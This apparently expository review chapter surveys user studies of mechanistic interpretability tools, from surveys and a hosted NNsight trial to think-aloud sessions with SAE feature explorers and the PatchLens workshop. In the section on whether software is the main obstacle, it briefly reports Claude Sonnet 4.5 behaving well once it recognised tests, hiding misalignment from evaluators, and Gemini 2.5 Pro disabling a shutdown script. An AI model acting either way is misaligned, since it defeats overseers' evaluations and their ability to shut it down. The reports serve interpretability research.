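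The team told respondents to assume that each imagined tool worked. Many strongly agreed that an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers, able to comment on drafts, would help them. It may well help, but it is unrelated to the slow coding that respondents mentioned when describing their own work. Slow coding was the only complaint about interpretability software, and a developer who looked only at the answers about imagined tools would have missed it.

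The survey also predates NNsight, TransformerBridge and attribution graphs, and respondents had language models of GPT-3's generation in mind. The team used GPT-3 to summarise the open-ended answers, which may have dropped unusual remarks. Only one or two answers were about interpretability code, so the results can't establish how common the problem was even in 2022.

Fabian Degen, who had helped build TransformerLens 3.0, ran a survey in 2026 that was much closer to the subject. It was a form that took about five minutes, open to AI safety researchers until 1 September. After asking about their field, experience and workplace, Degen asked which tools they wished existed. He suggested that they think about:

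- what they keep having to implement and would rather import from a library
- which features they miss in a tool they already use
- which experiments they can't run because no tool for them exists

These suggestions avoid some of the weaknesses of simply asking people what they want, because the first draws on past work and the last covers experiments that never happened. But a form doesn't allow follow-up questions, so if someone writes "better caching", Degen can't ask which experiment they were running, how much time they lost, or whether an existing library already does what they need.

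Degen wanted to give newcomers a list of open-source projects that experienced researchers would use. He planned to publish the results with a breakdown by field and seniority, which would let readers separate interpretability researchers from the rest. No results seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

### A trial with users of a hosted service

The fullest published feedback from mechanistic interpretability researchers comes from a trial of a hosted service. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe a European version of NDIF that they set up at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Between 12 May and 25 June 2025, they gave 16 researchers from seven countries free access to eight GPUs through NNsight. The organisers had selected the researchers from 29 applicants for their expertise and need for computing power.

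The organisers also considered whether a proposed experiment would run on their hardware. This made sense for a trial, but people whose work needed something the service couldn't offer were less likely to take part, so the feedback will understate those needs.

Participants gave the service an average of 4.2 out of 5 for how easy it was to learn and use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. They liked being able to work on models without owning the hardware, and often preferred NNsight to TransformerLens for that reason. The comparison isn't neutral, since they had applied for a service that runs on NNsight. The organisers were also evaluating their own platform.

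About half of those who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50 per cent, and one person estimated more than 50 per cent. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants responded but don't say how many. The percentages would fit six respondents, with three, two and one giving the respective time estimates, and five having partly integrated the service into their research (83.3 per cent). If there were six, each accounts for about 17 percentage points.

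The complaints are more informative than the ratings because they describe particular events. Some activation downloads took up to 30 minutes, and server problems interrupted experiments. Participants asked for automatic retries and better handling of lost connections. NNsight can avoid large downloads by computing results on the server, but the service had no built-in support for training SAEs there, so anyone training one would have had to download the activations first. This may explain some of the long waits.

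Many of the other requests were for things that already existed elsewhere. Participants wanted newer small models such as Qwen and Gemma 3, pages like Neuronpedia's, and a logit lens that ran on the server. They also asked for a function to extract activations and a way to run several steps in one job, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. These last two requests suggest that people kept rewriting the same connecting code. An interviewer could have checked this by asking to see their last few scripts.

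All respondents gave the top score to the idea that a no-code interface would help students and non-technical colleagues. They rated its overall relevance lower, at 4 out of 5, and some worried that hiding the details would make results harder to reproduce and interpret. Researchers who have seen a library write an activation to the wrong place have good reason to want access to the code.

The participants mostly used GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-parameter model that was also available. The NNsight developers had suggested that interpretability papers studied weak models partly because researchers lacked hardware and engineering. The service supplied both, so the participants' choices are evidence against that explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because the trial lasted only six weeks, and slow downloads and crashes made large models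 less attractive.

Server logs can be used to check what people say, since they cover everyone who used the service. Requests rose from a few in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June. Heithoff and colleagues attribute the rise to growing familiarity, although the approaching end of the trial could also have caused it. Repeated attempts after a crash also count as new requests, so heavy use doesn't necessarily mean that things went well.

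### The Northeastern interviews

An interview study at Northeastern University in Boston comes closest to covering this section's subject. Northeastern's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (3 November 2025) lists the project's title as "Understanding User Experiences with Mechanistic Interpretability". The investigators planned to ask researchers about their projects, how they use and perceive interpretability techniques, and the difficulties they face now and expect later. Three of the four investigators also worked on PatchLens, the browser tool that Lincroft and colleagues designed for newcomers.

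The investigators planned one interview of 15 to 30 minutes per person, compared with an average of 52 minutes in the study by Hong and colleagues. Half an hour is enough to discuss one recent experiment in detail, but probably not to also cover someone's tools, past projects and abandoned ideas. They also planned to interview researchers from other disciplines, whose difficulties may be quite different from those of someone who traces circuits full time. The results will be much more useful if the investigators report the groups separately.

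No findings from these interviews appear to have been published by early October 2026. The information sheet shows what the investigators meant to ask, but not how many people they interviewed or what those people said.

### Earlier interviews with machine-learning practitioners

Lincroft and colleagues note that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability output concerns non-mechanistic methods. One example is the study by Hong and colleagues, who interviewed 22 people from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. Most were data scientists who used models to assess loans, predict medical risks or rank advertisements. The researchers chose interviews over observation to cover many industries, so their findings about daily work depend on what participants remembered and chose to tell them.

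Several of the reported problems would be familiar to anyone who reverse-engineers networks. One participant used LIME, which explains a prediction by estimating how much each input contributed to it, and got very different explanations after changing the random seed. SAEs trained from different seeds likewise produce partly different lists of features. In both cases, a user who runs the method once sees a clear answer and no sign that a second run would give a different one.

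Another participant described the "grueling" work of finding out whether a fault lay in the model or in the data systems around it. A patching experiment that doesn't change the model's answer raises the same difficulty. Participants also lacked good tools for comparing models, though they compared them constantly as they built new versions. Interpretability researchers face a similar task when they compare two SAEs, or two circuits from different algorithms.

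Most of the participants who discussed neural networks wanted better tools for understanding how a model arrives at its predictions, which is roughly what mechanistic interpretability tries to provide. But they described this need in general terms in 2020, before tools such as attribution graphs existed, so their answers don't show whether they would want a graph with 55 nodes to label by hand.

Other findings don't apply to interpretability researchers, because these practitioners had to satisfy people outside their team. A bank employee who rejects a loan application needs a reason to give the customer, and a doctor wants to know why a model flagged a patient as at risk. Much of the work Hong and colleagues describe is negotiation with managers, auditors and subject experts. An interpretability researcher's audience is mostly other researchers, who can rerun the experiment.

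The word "feature" also means something different here. In a loan model, the features are inputs such as income, whose meaning the model's builders know. A banker can look at a list of the most influential features and object to one that makes no sense. Nobody has comparable expertise about layer 20 of a language model. Researchers who reverse-engineer these models therefore cannot directly copy practitioners, who ask a domain expert to check an explanation, and have to test explanations with interventions.

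*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text data at one large technology company. The participants had different tasks but nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods. These difficulties came from how they formulated problems, the need to involve other people, and the lack of standard practices across teams. The researchers then showed early design sketches to seven practitioners and concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular guidance while they worked.

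The idea plausibly applies to mechanistic interpretability, where methods and software change quickly. A person who knew TransformerLens well in 2025 had to learn in 2026 that version 3 no longer processes the weights by default. Help shown when someone loads a model would reach this person, but a beginners' tutorial probably would not. However, the conclusion is based on seven people at one company, none of whom is known to have been reverse-engineering a network, so it is still a hypothesis for tool developers to test.

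### What researchers say about their own work

Neel Nanda has written that he built TransformerLens because he was unhappy with the open-source tools available for mechanistic interpretability research. He has also described feedback loops of minutes or even seconds as one of the field's attractions.

Speed matters in exploratory work because each result determines the next experiment. A researcher who finds that the "Tower" activation matters at layer 20 will want to look next at layers 15 and 25, or at another landmark. More GPUs don't help much if the researcher can't choose the next experiment until the last one finishes. Someone who waits 30 minutes for each result can get through at most eight steps in a four-hour afternoon, while someone who waits 30 seconds is limited by how fast they can think.

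In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez make a similar case for alignment research in general. Perez gives "getting ideas to work quickly" 70 per cent of the weight in what makes a strong collaborator, and the two released code to help others do this. Like Nanda, they put effort into sharing tools, so they naturally consider tools important, and researchers who were content with their software had less reason to write about it.

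Faster software also does not always speed up the slowest part of the work. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Computing the attribution graph faster would save little of that time, since most of it is spent reading and grouping features. Nanda's account describes patching on small models well, but not the work of interpreting these graphs.

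Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems is a collective account by people in the field. It covers both technical problems and socio-technical ones, such as how to turn progress in interpretability into something policymakers can use. That problem arises after a researcher has a result. Sharkey and colleagues also remark that proper validation takes a lot of time and labour, which is more relevant to the design of tools.

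### Whether software is the main obstacle

All of these studies assume that better tools would lead to better research. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* questions how much difference better tools make. The company's mechanistic interpretability team, which Nanda has led, argues that researchers can easily work for months without making real progress. The team's main remedy is to choose problems more carefully and try simple methods first.

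The team recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a larger goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, for example, researchers could train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether colleagues who don't know the aim can discover it. The researchers would learn something from whether their colleagues succeed, but they may not learn anything from a lower reconstruction error or a convincing dashboard.

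The argument draws on the team's own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. It now considers this a tactical mistake, because it didn't know how much error would be acceptable for any purpose. It learned more from practical tasks, such as the comparison with linear probes. With a faster library, the team could have trained more SAEs in 2024, but it still would not have known whether they were useful.

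One case suggests that elaborate interpretability tools are sometimes unnecessary. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a steering vector, a direction in activation space, and subtracted it from the model's activations. This partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and the measured rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this method, which needs only a way to read and change activations.

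The other example required no access to activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving a series of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

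This objection matters for the design of user studies. If an interviewer recruits people who trace circuits and asks what slows them down, they will describe difficulties with tracing circuits. They are unlikely to mention that reading the model's output might have answered their question in an hour. The interviewer would have to ask why they chose the problem, what they tried first and what they would have done with the answer. One respondent to the 2022 survey raised the issue unprompted, saying the biggest bottleneck was being unsure whether an idea was any good.

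Still, the team picked the examples to illustrate its position, and nobody has measured how much time researchers lose to badly chosen problems compared with bad software. The team's conclusions also reflect its priorities, since it wants to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well and prefers work that yields benefits within about ten years. It acknowledges that parts of its approach matter less to researchers who aim for scientific understanding, though it thinks they too should check their insights on objective tasks.

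Lindsey disagrees with part of the advice. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began because his team was curious what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. In another project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in activation space associated with the model's usual assistant character. People who work this way run many experiments that lead nowhere, so software that makes each one quick helps them a great deal.

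The DeepMind team's own advice also depends on software. The team recommends starting with the simplest and least demanding methods, but which methods are simple depends on the tools researchers already have. For example, it says researchers who have trained transcoders and can easily generate attribution graphs should use the graphs as a standard tool. For everyone else, producing these graphs is a major engineering project. The team also welcomes new infrastructure and datasets, provided that researchers have first identified what is limiting their progress on a proxy task.

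## What experts do when they try a prototype tool

Developers also let people try a prototype and watch what they do with it, because an interview about past work can't cover a tool that doesn't exist yet. In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they use the tool. Their comments can explain problems that an observer would otherwise only notice. For example, someone who has stared at a ranked list for two minutes might say they can't tell which end is the good one, so the developer knows what to change.

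At least five such studies concern tools for looking inside neural networks. The smallest had three participants and the largest twelve, and no session lasted more than three hours.

### From requirements to a prototype

*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) covers the development of a tool from first interviews to evaluation. The tool was built for people who develop neural networks rather than reverse-engineer them, so the study is useful mainly as an example of the procedure.

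They began by interviewing three developers about how they found faults in their models. All three had their own ways of tracking model versions, often using filenames, folders and small scripts, and wanted software to show what had changed between two versions. The developers also asked for performance charts, diagrams of the architecture at several levels of detail, and warnings about careless mistakes, such as applying the same function twice after a layer. Some had no interest in seeing activations, while others described problems for which they had needed them.

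Four people then tried the prototype in sessions of about two hours, working on small image models that Spinner and colleagues had trained in advance. Two of them had also taken part in the interviews. All four completed the first two tasks, in 22 to 40 minutes. The fastest was the least experienced, and reached the same conclusions as the others with a shallower analysis.

Three of the four experts wanted a confusion matrix, a table that shows which classes a model mistakes for which, but the tool lacked one. Two of the three had taken part in the original interviews, yet none of the five requirements from those interviews mentions one. They apparently noticed the need only when they had a task to solve. The developers added the table after the study.

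The organisers stepped in whenever a participant couldn't find a function. Someone working alone would have been stuck, so the completion times make the tool look easier to use than it is. The design would also be hard to transfer to language models because iNNspector saves activations in advance, and those for 18 small handwritten-digit models filled about 70 GB.

### Finding relevant features

A researcher who opens a dictionary of SAE features has to decide which of several thousand to look at. SAEfarer, which Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses the model's mistakes as a guide. It works with models that sort texts into classes. The one in the study sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology, and its SAE has 6,144 features. The user picks a predicted class and a true class, for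 example business and science, and the tool ranks the features by

score = (science articles that activate the feature and that the model calls business) / (all articles that activate the feature)

A feature at the top of this list may reveal what kind of science article the model gets wrong. Kerrigan and colleagues caution that the ranking shows a correlation and doesn't establish that the model uses the feature. The ranking also counts strong and weak activations alike, though one of their features responded to nuclear weapons at its strongest and to international conflict in general at lower strengths.

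The participants were five PhD students researching machine-learning interpretability who already knew about SAEs. Each joined a two-hour video call. After a tutorial and some practice questions, they had 30 minutes to explore the news model freely. They then filled in a questionnaire and answered interview questions, and the developers ran a thematic analysis of the transcripts.

The students found the rankings helpful, though some didn't immediately see how to sort features by error rate. They often asked to see the whole article, since the tool showed only the word on which a feature fired most strongly and a few words around it. For some features with a high error rate, the model's confusion seemed reasonable to the students, but they couldn't tell from the snippet whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled.

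The snippets were also hard to check. A student who pasted one into the tool's test box could get different activations, because the feature had partly responded to text outside the snippet. Tian and colleagues saw the same effect in their sensitivity tests, where some features stopped firing on shortened texts.

SAEfarer presents features one at a time, but the students wanted to see how features relate to each other. Most wanted to start from a text and see every feature that fires on it. Three were interested in groups of features that fire together, and three wanted to search for features by the words that activate them.

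Some students also doubted the SAEs themselves. They found features that had no clear meaning or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own examples. One called SAEfarer a nice tool but said "it will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". The five students gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". That score is compatible with the complaint because the questionnaire measures the usability of the interface, not the quality of the SAEs.

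With ConceptViz, the user starts from a concept instead of a mistake, by typing a word such as "plant". The tool suggests a more precise query, shows which layers have SAEs with matching labels, and arranges the features on a map by meaning. The user can then test a feature on new sentences or steer the model with it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) drew the tool's requirements from the research literature and existing tools.

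An expert demonstrating the tool searched for "plant" and found a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool flagged a text that had little to do with the label but on which the feature fired strongly. In that text, "plant" meant a factory. The feature evidently responded to the word "plant" as well as to vegetation, but the label described only vegetation.

For their user study, Li and colleagues recruited 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science who had taken part in language-model research. All knew something about SAEs, but only three had done research on explaining AI models. The 80-minute session had four equal parts: training, a guided search for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", free exploration of a concept the participant chose, and a questionnaire with an interview.

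The averages for the ten questions ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. Of the 120 individual answers, 116 were positive and four were neutral. Developers can learn little from ratings this uniform. Ease of learning had the lowest average, but it was only a third of a point below the highest, which is the difference made by four people choosing "agree" instead of "strongly agree".

In the interviews, one participant said that users sometimes need several attempts at steering before they learn anything from it. Another wanted a diagram of a transformer, to connect the displays to the parts of the model. Li and colleagues report what participants thought of the tool, but not how many found a suitable feature for "negative emotions".

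### Judging automatic labels

ConceptViz depends on automatic labels, which can be wrong. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for finding faulty labels and working out what went wrong. If the feature itself is bad, somebody has to retrain the SAE. If the feature is good and the language model described it badly, a better prompt may be enough. The expert sorts features into five categories:

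| Category | What the expert finds | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | SAE |
| Noisy activation | The texts that activate the feature have nothing in common | SAE |
| Missed syntax | The label omits a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Labelling model |
| Missed context | The label omits a shared topic, domain or tone | Labelling model |
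| Well explained | The label fits the texts | None |

For each feature, the tool shows labels from three language models and highlights the phrases they agree on. The expert sorts a few features by hand, and a classifier learns from these decisions and sorts the rest.

Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience used the tool on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each session took three hours, including a 30-minute tutorial and about two hours of sorting. Each decision took roughly half a minute to a minute. By the end, each researcher had put 85 to 106 features into a final category by hand, less than 1 per cent of the total.

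Some faults were visible only when an expert compared two features. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another fired on "state". Each looked reasonable alone, but comparing them showed that the first feature covered the prefix except for the word "state", which is an arbitrary way to divide it. This is a reason to let users look at several features together, as the SAEfarer participants wanted.

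Reading the machine's labels first seems to have misled one of the three experts, who later reversed three verdicts. For one feature, the labels had the idea of "missing" in common. The expert looked for that idea in the texts, found few matches and marked the labels as inadequate, but accepted them after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The other two experts studied the texts and formed a guess before they looked at the labels. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools make users look at the texts first. With only three experts, the study can't separate the effect of reading order from differences between the experts, but the advice is easy to follow.

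One participant had evaluated SAE features in spreadsheets for an earlier project and said that a tool like DECODE "would have been much more convenient". Such direct accounts of how interpretability researchers have done this work are rare. Another participant, who had never used a feature-exploration tool, wanted to type in text to see whether a feature fired. Neuronpedia already lets users do this, but DECODE does not.

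All three experts found it hardest to decide what a bad label had missed, and said choosing confidence thresholds for the automatic sorting added to their mental load. The label scores had little influence on them. The one expert who consulted the scores kept the original verdict every time.

Kim and colleagues also tested how accurate the verdicts were. One of them, with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, spent about eight hours making a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. They then scored the verdicts against this set using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare and common categories equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

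| Source of the verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert's session, complete | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert's session, hand-sorted features only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert's session, classifier-sorted features only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Three experts' sessions combined | 0.62 |

Two hours of expert work produced a result barely better than the automatic scores. The hand-sorted features did much better, so most of the loss came from the classifier. The test is biased in favour of combining the three sessions, which appears to solve the problem. It used only features that at least one expert had sorted by hand, so all the combined verdicts were human. Verdicts for the other 16,000 or so features would still come from automatic sorting.

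The experts were much better than the automatic scores at identifying noisy features, which the average does not show. In their sessions, the experts identified 67 to 87 per cent of these features, while the scores identified only 10 per cent and rated most of the rest as well explained. A researcher who relied on the scores would have accepted many features that have no coherent meaning.

Noise was the most common fault in all three sessions, at 43 to 46 per cent of all features. Counts of the rarer faults varied widely. One session ended with 70 features in the "missed syntax" category, based on three hand-sorted examples, and another ended with 1,187, based on six. The reference set reflects one developer's reading of categories that the developers had defined, so it is not independent.

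### Steering instead of looking

The experts who used DECODE could examine features but not change them. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can change features. They knew of only two earlier works that had measured people's responses to steering. One was the ConceptViz study, and in the other, 190 people rated the emotion in text from a steered model.

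Labarta and colleagues recruited eight machine-learning researchers and engineers whose work ranged from image models to weather forecasting. Some knew SAEs well, and others had never used an explanation method. Only one had steered a model before. In think-aloud sessions of about 40 minutes, each used SemanticLens, a web tool that finds SAE features in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

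SemanticLens ranks features by their attribution, which estimates how much each one contributed to a prediction:

attribution = a × (slope of the prediction score with respect to a)

Here a is the feature's activation. A slider lets the user choose a value m between −1 and 1, and the tool reruns the model with

new activation = a × (1 + m)

Setting the slider to −1 turns the feature off, and setting it to 1 doubles its activation. If a feature has an activation of 4 and the slope of the score with respect to that activation is 2, its attribution is 8. Turning the feature off should therefore lower the score by 8, provided that the slope stays constant. Like attribution patching, this is only an estimate, and the user can test it by moving the slider to −1 and checking how much the score actually changes.

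The participants investigated two faults in the model. In the first task, writing on an image misled the model, so it might answer "zebra" for a banana. In the second, the model assigned lower-status jobs when a picture showed a woman instead of a man. In each task, participants started with only the attributions and example images. The organisers switched on the slider once participants had a hypothesis or could get no further.

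All eight participants corrected both faults, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first task and 1.5 in the second. When they had only the attributions, they talked about which features seemed connected to the mistake. With the slider, all eight changed a feature and checked the result at least once, and six stated a hypothesis beforehand. One predicted that reducing a certain feature's influence would change the answer to "CEO", then confirmed it.

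Six participants said they trusted an explanation because they had seen the model respond as expected. Before the slider was available, two had expressed strong trust because the explanation looked plausible. Three would trust the results only after further checks, such as measuring accuracy on a full test set.

Seven of the eight experts switched off suspicious features, while only two strengthened features that favoured the right answer. One did both. Labarta and colleagues suspect that their interface encouraged switching features off by putting those that contributed most to the wrong answer at the top. Switching features off and strengthening them test different things, as do the two directions of activation patching, so someone who does only one can miss a feature that matters.

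One participant never worked out that the writing caused the first mistake, but still corrected it on the fourth attempt by moving sliders and watching the result. The tool displayed the correct answer for every image, so anyone could keep making changes until the result matched it. A correction is therefore weak evidence that the person understood the fault.

Another participant called the correction "a proof for the hypothesis", but it proves only that the feature contributed to the mistake on that image. Five participants, including this one, pointed out limits to their conclusions without being asked. One of them doubted that the features were independent.

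Only one of the eight participants understood how the slider worked. Four thought that it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought of it as fine-tuning. The slider multiplies a feature's existing activation, so it can't switch on a feature whose activation is zero. A user who doesn't know this may turn an inactive feature up to the maximum, see no change and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

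Seven participants valued the example images for each feature, but four found the text descriptions confusing. When the organisers asked about risks, seven named at least one:

- Three feared that changing one feature could have side effects on others.
- Two thought that too much steering could make the model worse overall.
- Three said that correcting a single image doesn't show that the correction works in general.

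One of the participants who worried about side effects suggested a score that shows how a change affects the model's performance elsewhere. The participant with steering experience wanted evidence that a correction works across different datasets.

Participants always used the slider second, so they had more practice by then. The task about jobs always followed the task about writing, which may explain why it took fewer attempts. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The main result also calls for caution because trying the slider was the obvious next step for participants who had just been given it, along with a ranked list, and had formed a suspicion. The session shows that people can test hypotheses this way, but it doesn't establish whether they would choose to do so in their own research.

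### How much a few sessions can show

The formula for interviews, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, applies to test sessions too. For the five studies, it gives these chances of seeing a problem at least once:

| Study | Sessions | Problem affects 10% of users | Problem affects 30% | Problem affects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Spinner and colleagues | 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
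| Kerrigan and colleagues | 5 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Labarta and colleagues | 8 | 0.57 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | 0.72 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Five sessions are thus likely to reveal a problem that affects nearly a third of users, but will more often than not miss one that affects a tenth. Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the participants resembling a random sample of the tool's future users, and on everyone who could have the problem running into it during the session. Five PhD students with 30 minutes each are unlikely to meet either condition.

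Small samples are much worse at measuring how common something is. All eight SemanticLens participants tested hypotheses by steering, but the usual 95 per cent interval for the share of all such people who would do so starts at about 63 per cent. If the true share were 63 per cent, the chance of getting eight out of eight would be 0.63⁸, or about 2.5 per cent. Six of the eight based their trust on the model's responses, which gives an interval from 35 to 97 per cent, so people who do this could be a minority among researchers in general.

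SAEfarer's usability score has the same weakness. The five students gave it between 70 and 90 points, and the 95 per cent interval for the average is about 70 to 88.

Other findings need only one participant. One person corrected the model without understanding the fault, which shows that this can happen, even if it is rare. A feature that responds differently to a snippet than to the whole article will do so for anyone who pastes the same snippet. Such findings are about the tool or the SAE, so another researcher can check them without recruiting anybody.

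Different groups built SAEfarer and DECODE for different models, but participants in both studies found features with no coherent meaning. Tests of SAEs had already shown related faults. This agreement is another reason to trust the complaints more than the usability ratings from the same studies.

### Reasons to discount the praise

In all five studies, the people who built the tool also ran the evaluation, and participants who know this may soften their criticism. Two people who rated iNNspector had earlier helped set its requirements, so they were judging a tool designed partly around their own wishes.

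None of the studies had participants do the same task with an existing tool. Spinner and colleagues asked people to compare iNNspector with their usual way of working, but the participants had to imagine doing the task that way. One at first expected to do equally well with familiar tools, then changed his mind. Kim and colleagues compared their experts with automatic scores, which doesn't show whether DECODE is better than Neuronpedia or a spreadsheet.

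The developers also chose tasks that suited their tools. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the guided tasks to demonstrate the main functions of ConceptViz. In the SemanticLens study, the cause of each mistake was visible in the picture, and one participant asked for a problem they "genuinely could not figure out" on their own. A researcher investigating a new behaviour usually doesn't know the correct explanation, or whether the available features can express it.

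*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends harder tests, which measure what people can do with an explanation. Participants might predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, identify the cause of an error or propose a fix, and researchers would compare their results with those of people who had no explanation. In the SemanticLens study, for example, researchers could have asked participants to predict which of ten new images the same correction would fix. The person who found a correction by moving sliders would probably have done badly. The review warns that such studies are expensive and that the choice of participants can distort the results, because experts in another field may not understand an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers.

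The short sessions leave out most of the work in a research project. The developers had already prepared the model, the data and, where the tool needed one, the SAE. One iNNspector participant said the time saved would depend on how long it took to set up one's own models. A short session can also exaggerate problems that disappear with practice. One DECODE expert found the interface dense at first but had no difficulty after learning its structure.

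Other problems may take several weeks to appear. A researcher may find that a steering correction fails on the next dataset, or that a feature central to an explanation disappears when someone retrains the SAE. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how people would use SAEfarer over a longer period on their own models and data. The other four studies did not examine this kind of long-term use of their tools either. The six-week trial of the European NDIF service was closer to ordinary research, but it tested access to models, not tools for interpreting them.

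## Workshops and experiments with newcomers

Newcomers are much easier to recruit than interpretability researchers, so a study can include enough of them to compare two tools, which none of the expert sessions did. Lincroft and colleagues ran the most detailed study of this kind while developing PatchLens, the browser tool for the logit lens and activation patching. They held a workshop before designing the tool, piloted the first complete version, and then compared a revised version with another teaching tool in a randomised experiment.

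### A workshop with philosophy students

Thirteen philosophy graduate students took part in the workshop at a summer school on AI. None had a background in machine-learning research, and most knew language models only as users. They followed a tutorial in a notebook, a document that combines text with runnable code, and applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B. They then explored their own questions while the researchers took notes and collected surveys.

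Ten students completed the exploration, and nine of them found something potentially interesting. One student, who was looking for gender stereotypes, wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several earlier layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't know how to draw "firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior" from this. An experienced researcher couldn't have done so from one prompt either. "Steward" may have ranked highly because of a stereotype, or just because the word often occurs near "pilot". Telling these explanations apart would take many more prompts, including some with the genders reversed.

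Writing a suitable prompt could take several attempts. A student studying rhyme began with a "roses are red" verse, but the model completed it with a more common word that didn't rhyme. The student got the intended contrast only after revising the prompt. Another student produced so many variants of a prompt that they couldn't read all the graphs, and asked for a way to run the method separately from managing its results.

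The students also had trouble with the usual logit-lens display, a heatmap (a grid in which colour represents a number). Ten of the 13 were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, and the students struggled to connect the grid to the residual stream. In the notebook, they had to read function definitions and chain commands together even to answer simple questions.

Much of the session was spent on an unplanned discussion of why the model predicts a next token at every position and not just at the end. Some students also doubted that the results applied to their questions, because the workshop used a base model, which continues text and hasn't been trained as an assistant.

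Several students wanted to know whether the model used the information that the logit lens displayed. When asked what they would want in a tool, they described a causal test without being prompted to, so Lincroft and colleagues included activation patching in PatchLens.

Most students felt they understood text generation better after the workshop, but some, who had started out the most confident, became less confident that they could explain it. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a more realistic view of their own knowledge, since the same students were making competent observations. The workshop did not test understanding, so confusion could also explain the drop for some of them.

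### From five difficulties to a design

Lincroft and colleagues drew five design challenges from the workshop, earlier research and the methods themselves, and set one goal in response to each.

| Challenge | Goal | In PatchLens |
|---|---|---|
| Activations have no readable form, and newcomers can't relate the usual heatmap to the model | Show the residual stream as tokens, arranged as in the model | A grid with a row for each token position, a column for each layer, and arrows that trace the stream |
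| Running a method is only one part of an experiment | Guide the first experiments | Activities that supply a hypothesis and an interpretation, then leave more of the work to the learner |
| An informative negative result can look like a malfunction | Make sure that results can support a conclusion | Prompts that the activity's author has tested, with the option of entering others at any step |
| The output doesn't reveal how little a single result proves | Explain a result and its limits in the same place | Notes beside each view on what it does and doesn't show |
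| The model behaves differently from familiar chatbots | Offer large models and prepare learners for the difference | Models hosted by NDIF, and an introduction that describes the difference |

To patch an activation, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto the same layer of another prompt's grid. A third grid then shows the patched run. The user has already read the tokens in both cells, so they can see what they are moving and what they are replacing.

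The tested prompts make a failed patch easier to interpret. If a prompt pair is known to work and the answer doesn't change, the learner has probably put the activation in the wrong place. This doesn't help with a new research question, because nobody knows yet which patch should work.

PatchLens uses the plain logit lens because the tuned lens would have to be trained separately for every model and would require explaining a step that the model itself doesn't perform. Lincroft and colleagues accept that the plain lens is less accurate.

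### The pilot and the System Usability Scale

The first complete version went to ten philosophy students from a later year of the summer school. After a short introduction by an instructor, they spent two hours with the tool and a worksheet. Nine of them then filled in the System Usability Scale (SUS), a standard questionnaire with ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half the statements are favourable, for example that the system is easy to use, and half are unfavourable. The score is

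SUS = 2.5 × (sum of (rating − 1) for favourable statements + sum of (5 − rating) for unfavourable ones)

The questionnaire gives a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. Someone who chooses the neutral answer every time scores 50, and the usual benchmark for acceptable usability is 68. The students' scores for PatchLens ranged from 32.5 to 75 and averaged 51.9, close to neutral. Because only nine people answered, Lincroft and colleagues treated the score as a sign that the tool had problems, not as a measurement of its usability, and used the written answers to find out what the problems were.

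The students could use the interface but needed outside help to navigate it. The developers added a walkthrough that introduces each control and a short explanation of the setting that hides some layers. Several students had forgotten the difference between the two methods since the introduction, so the developers expanded the tutorial and linked explanations to each view. Two students lost confidence in the tool when prompts ending in a space gave misleading results. PatchLens now handles such spaces automatically.

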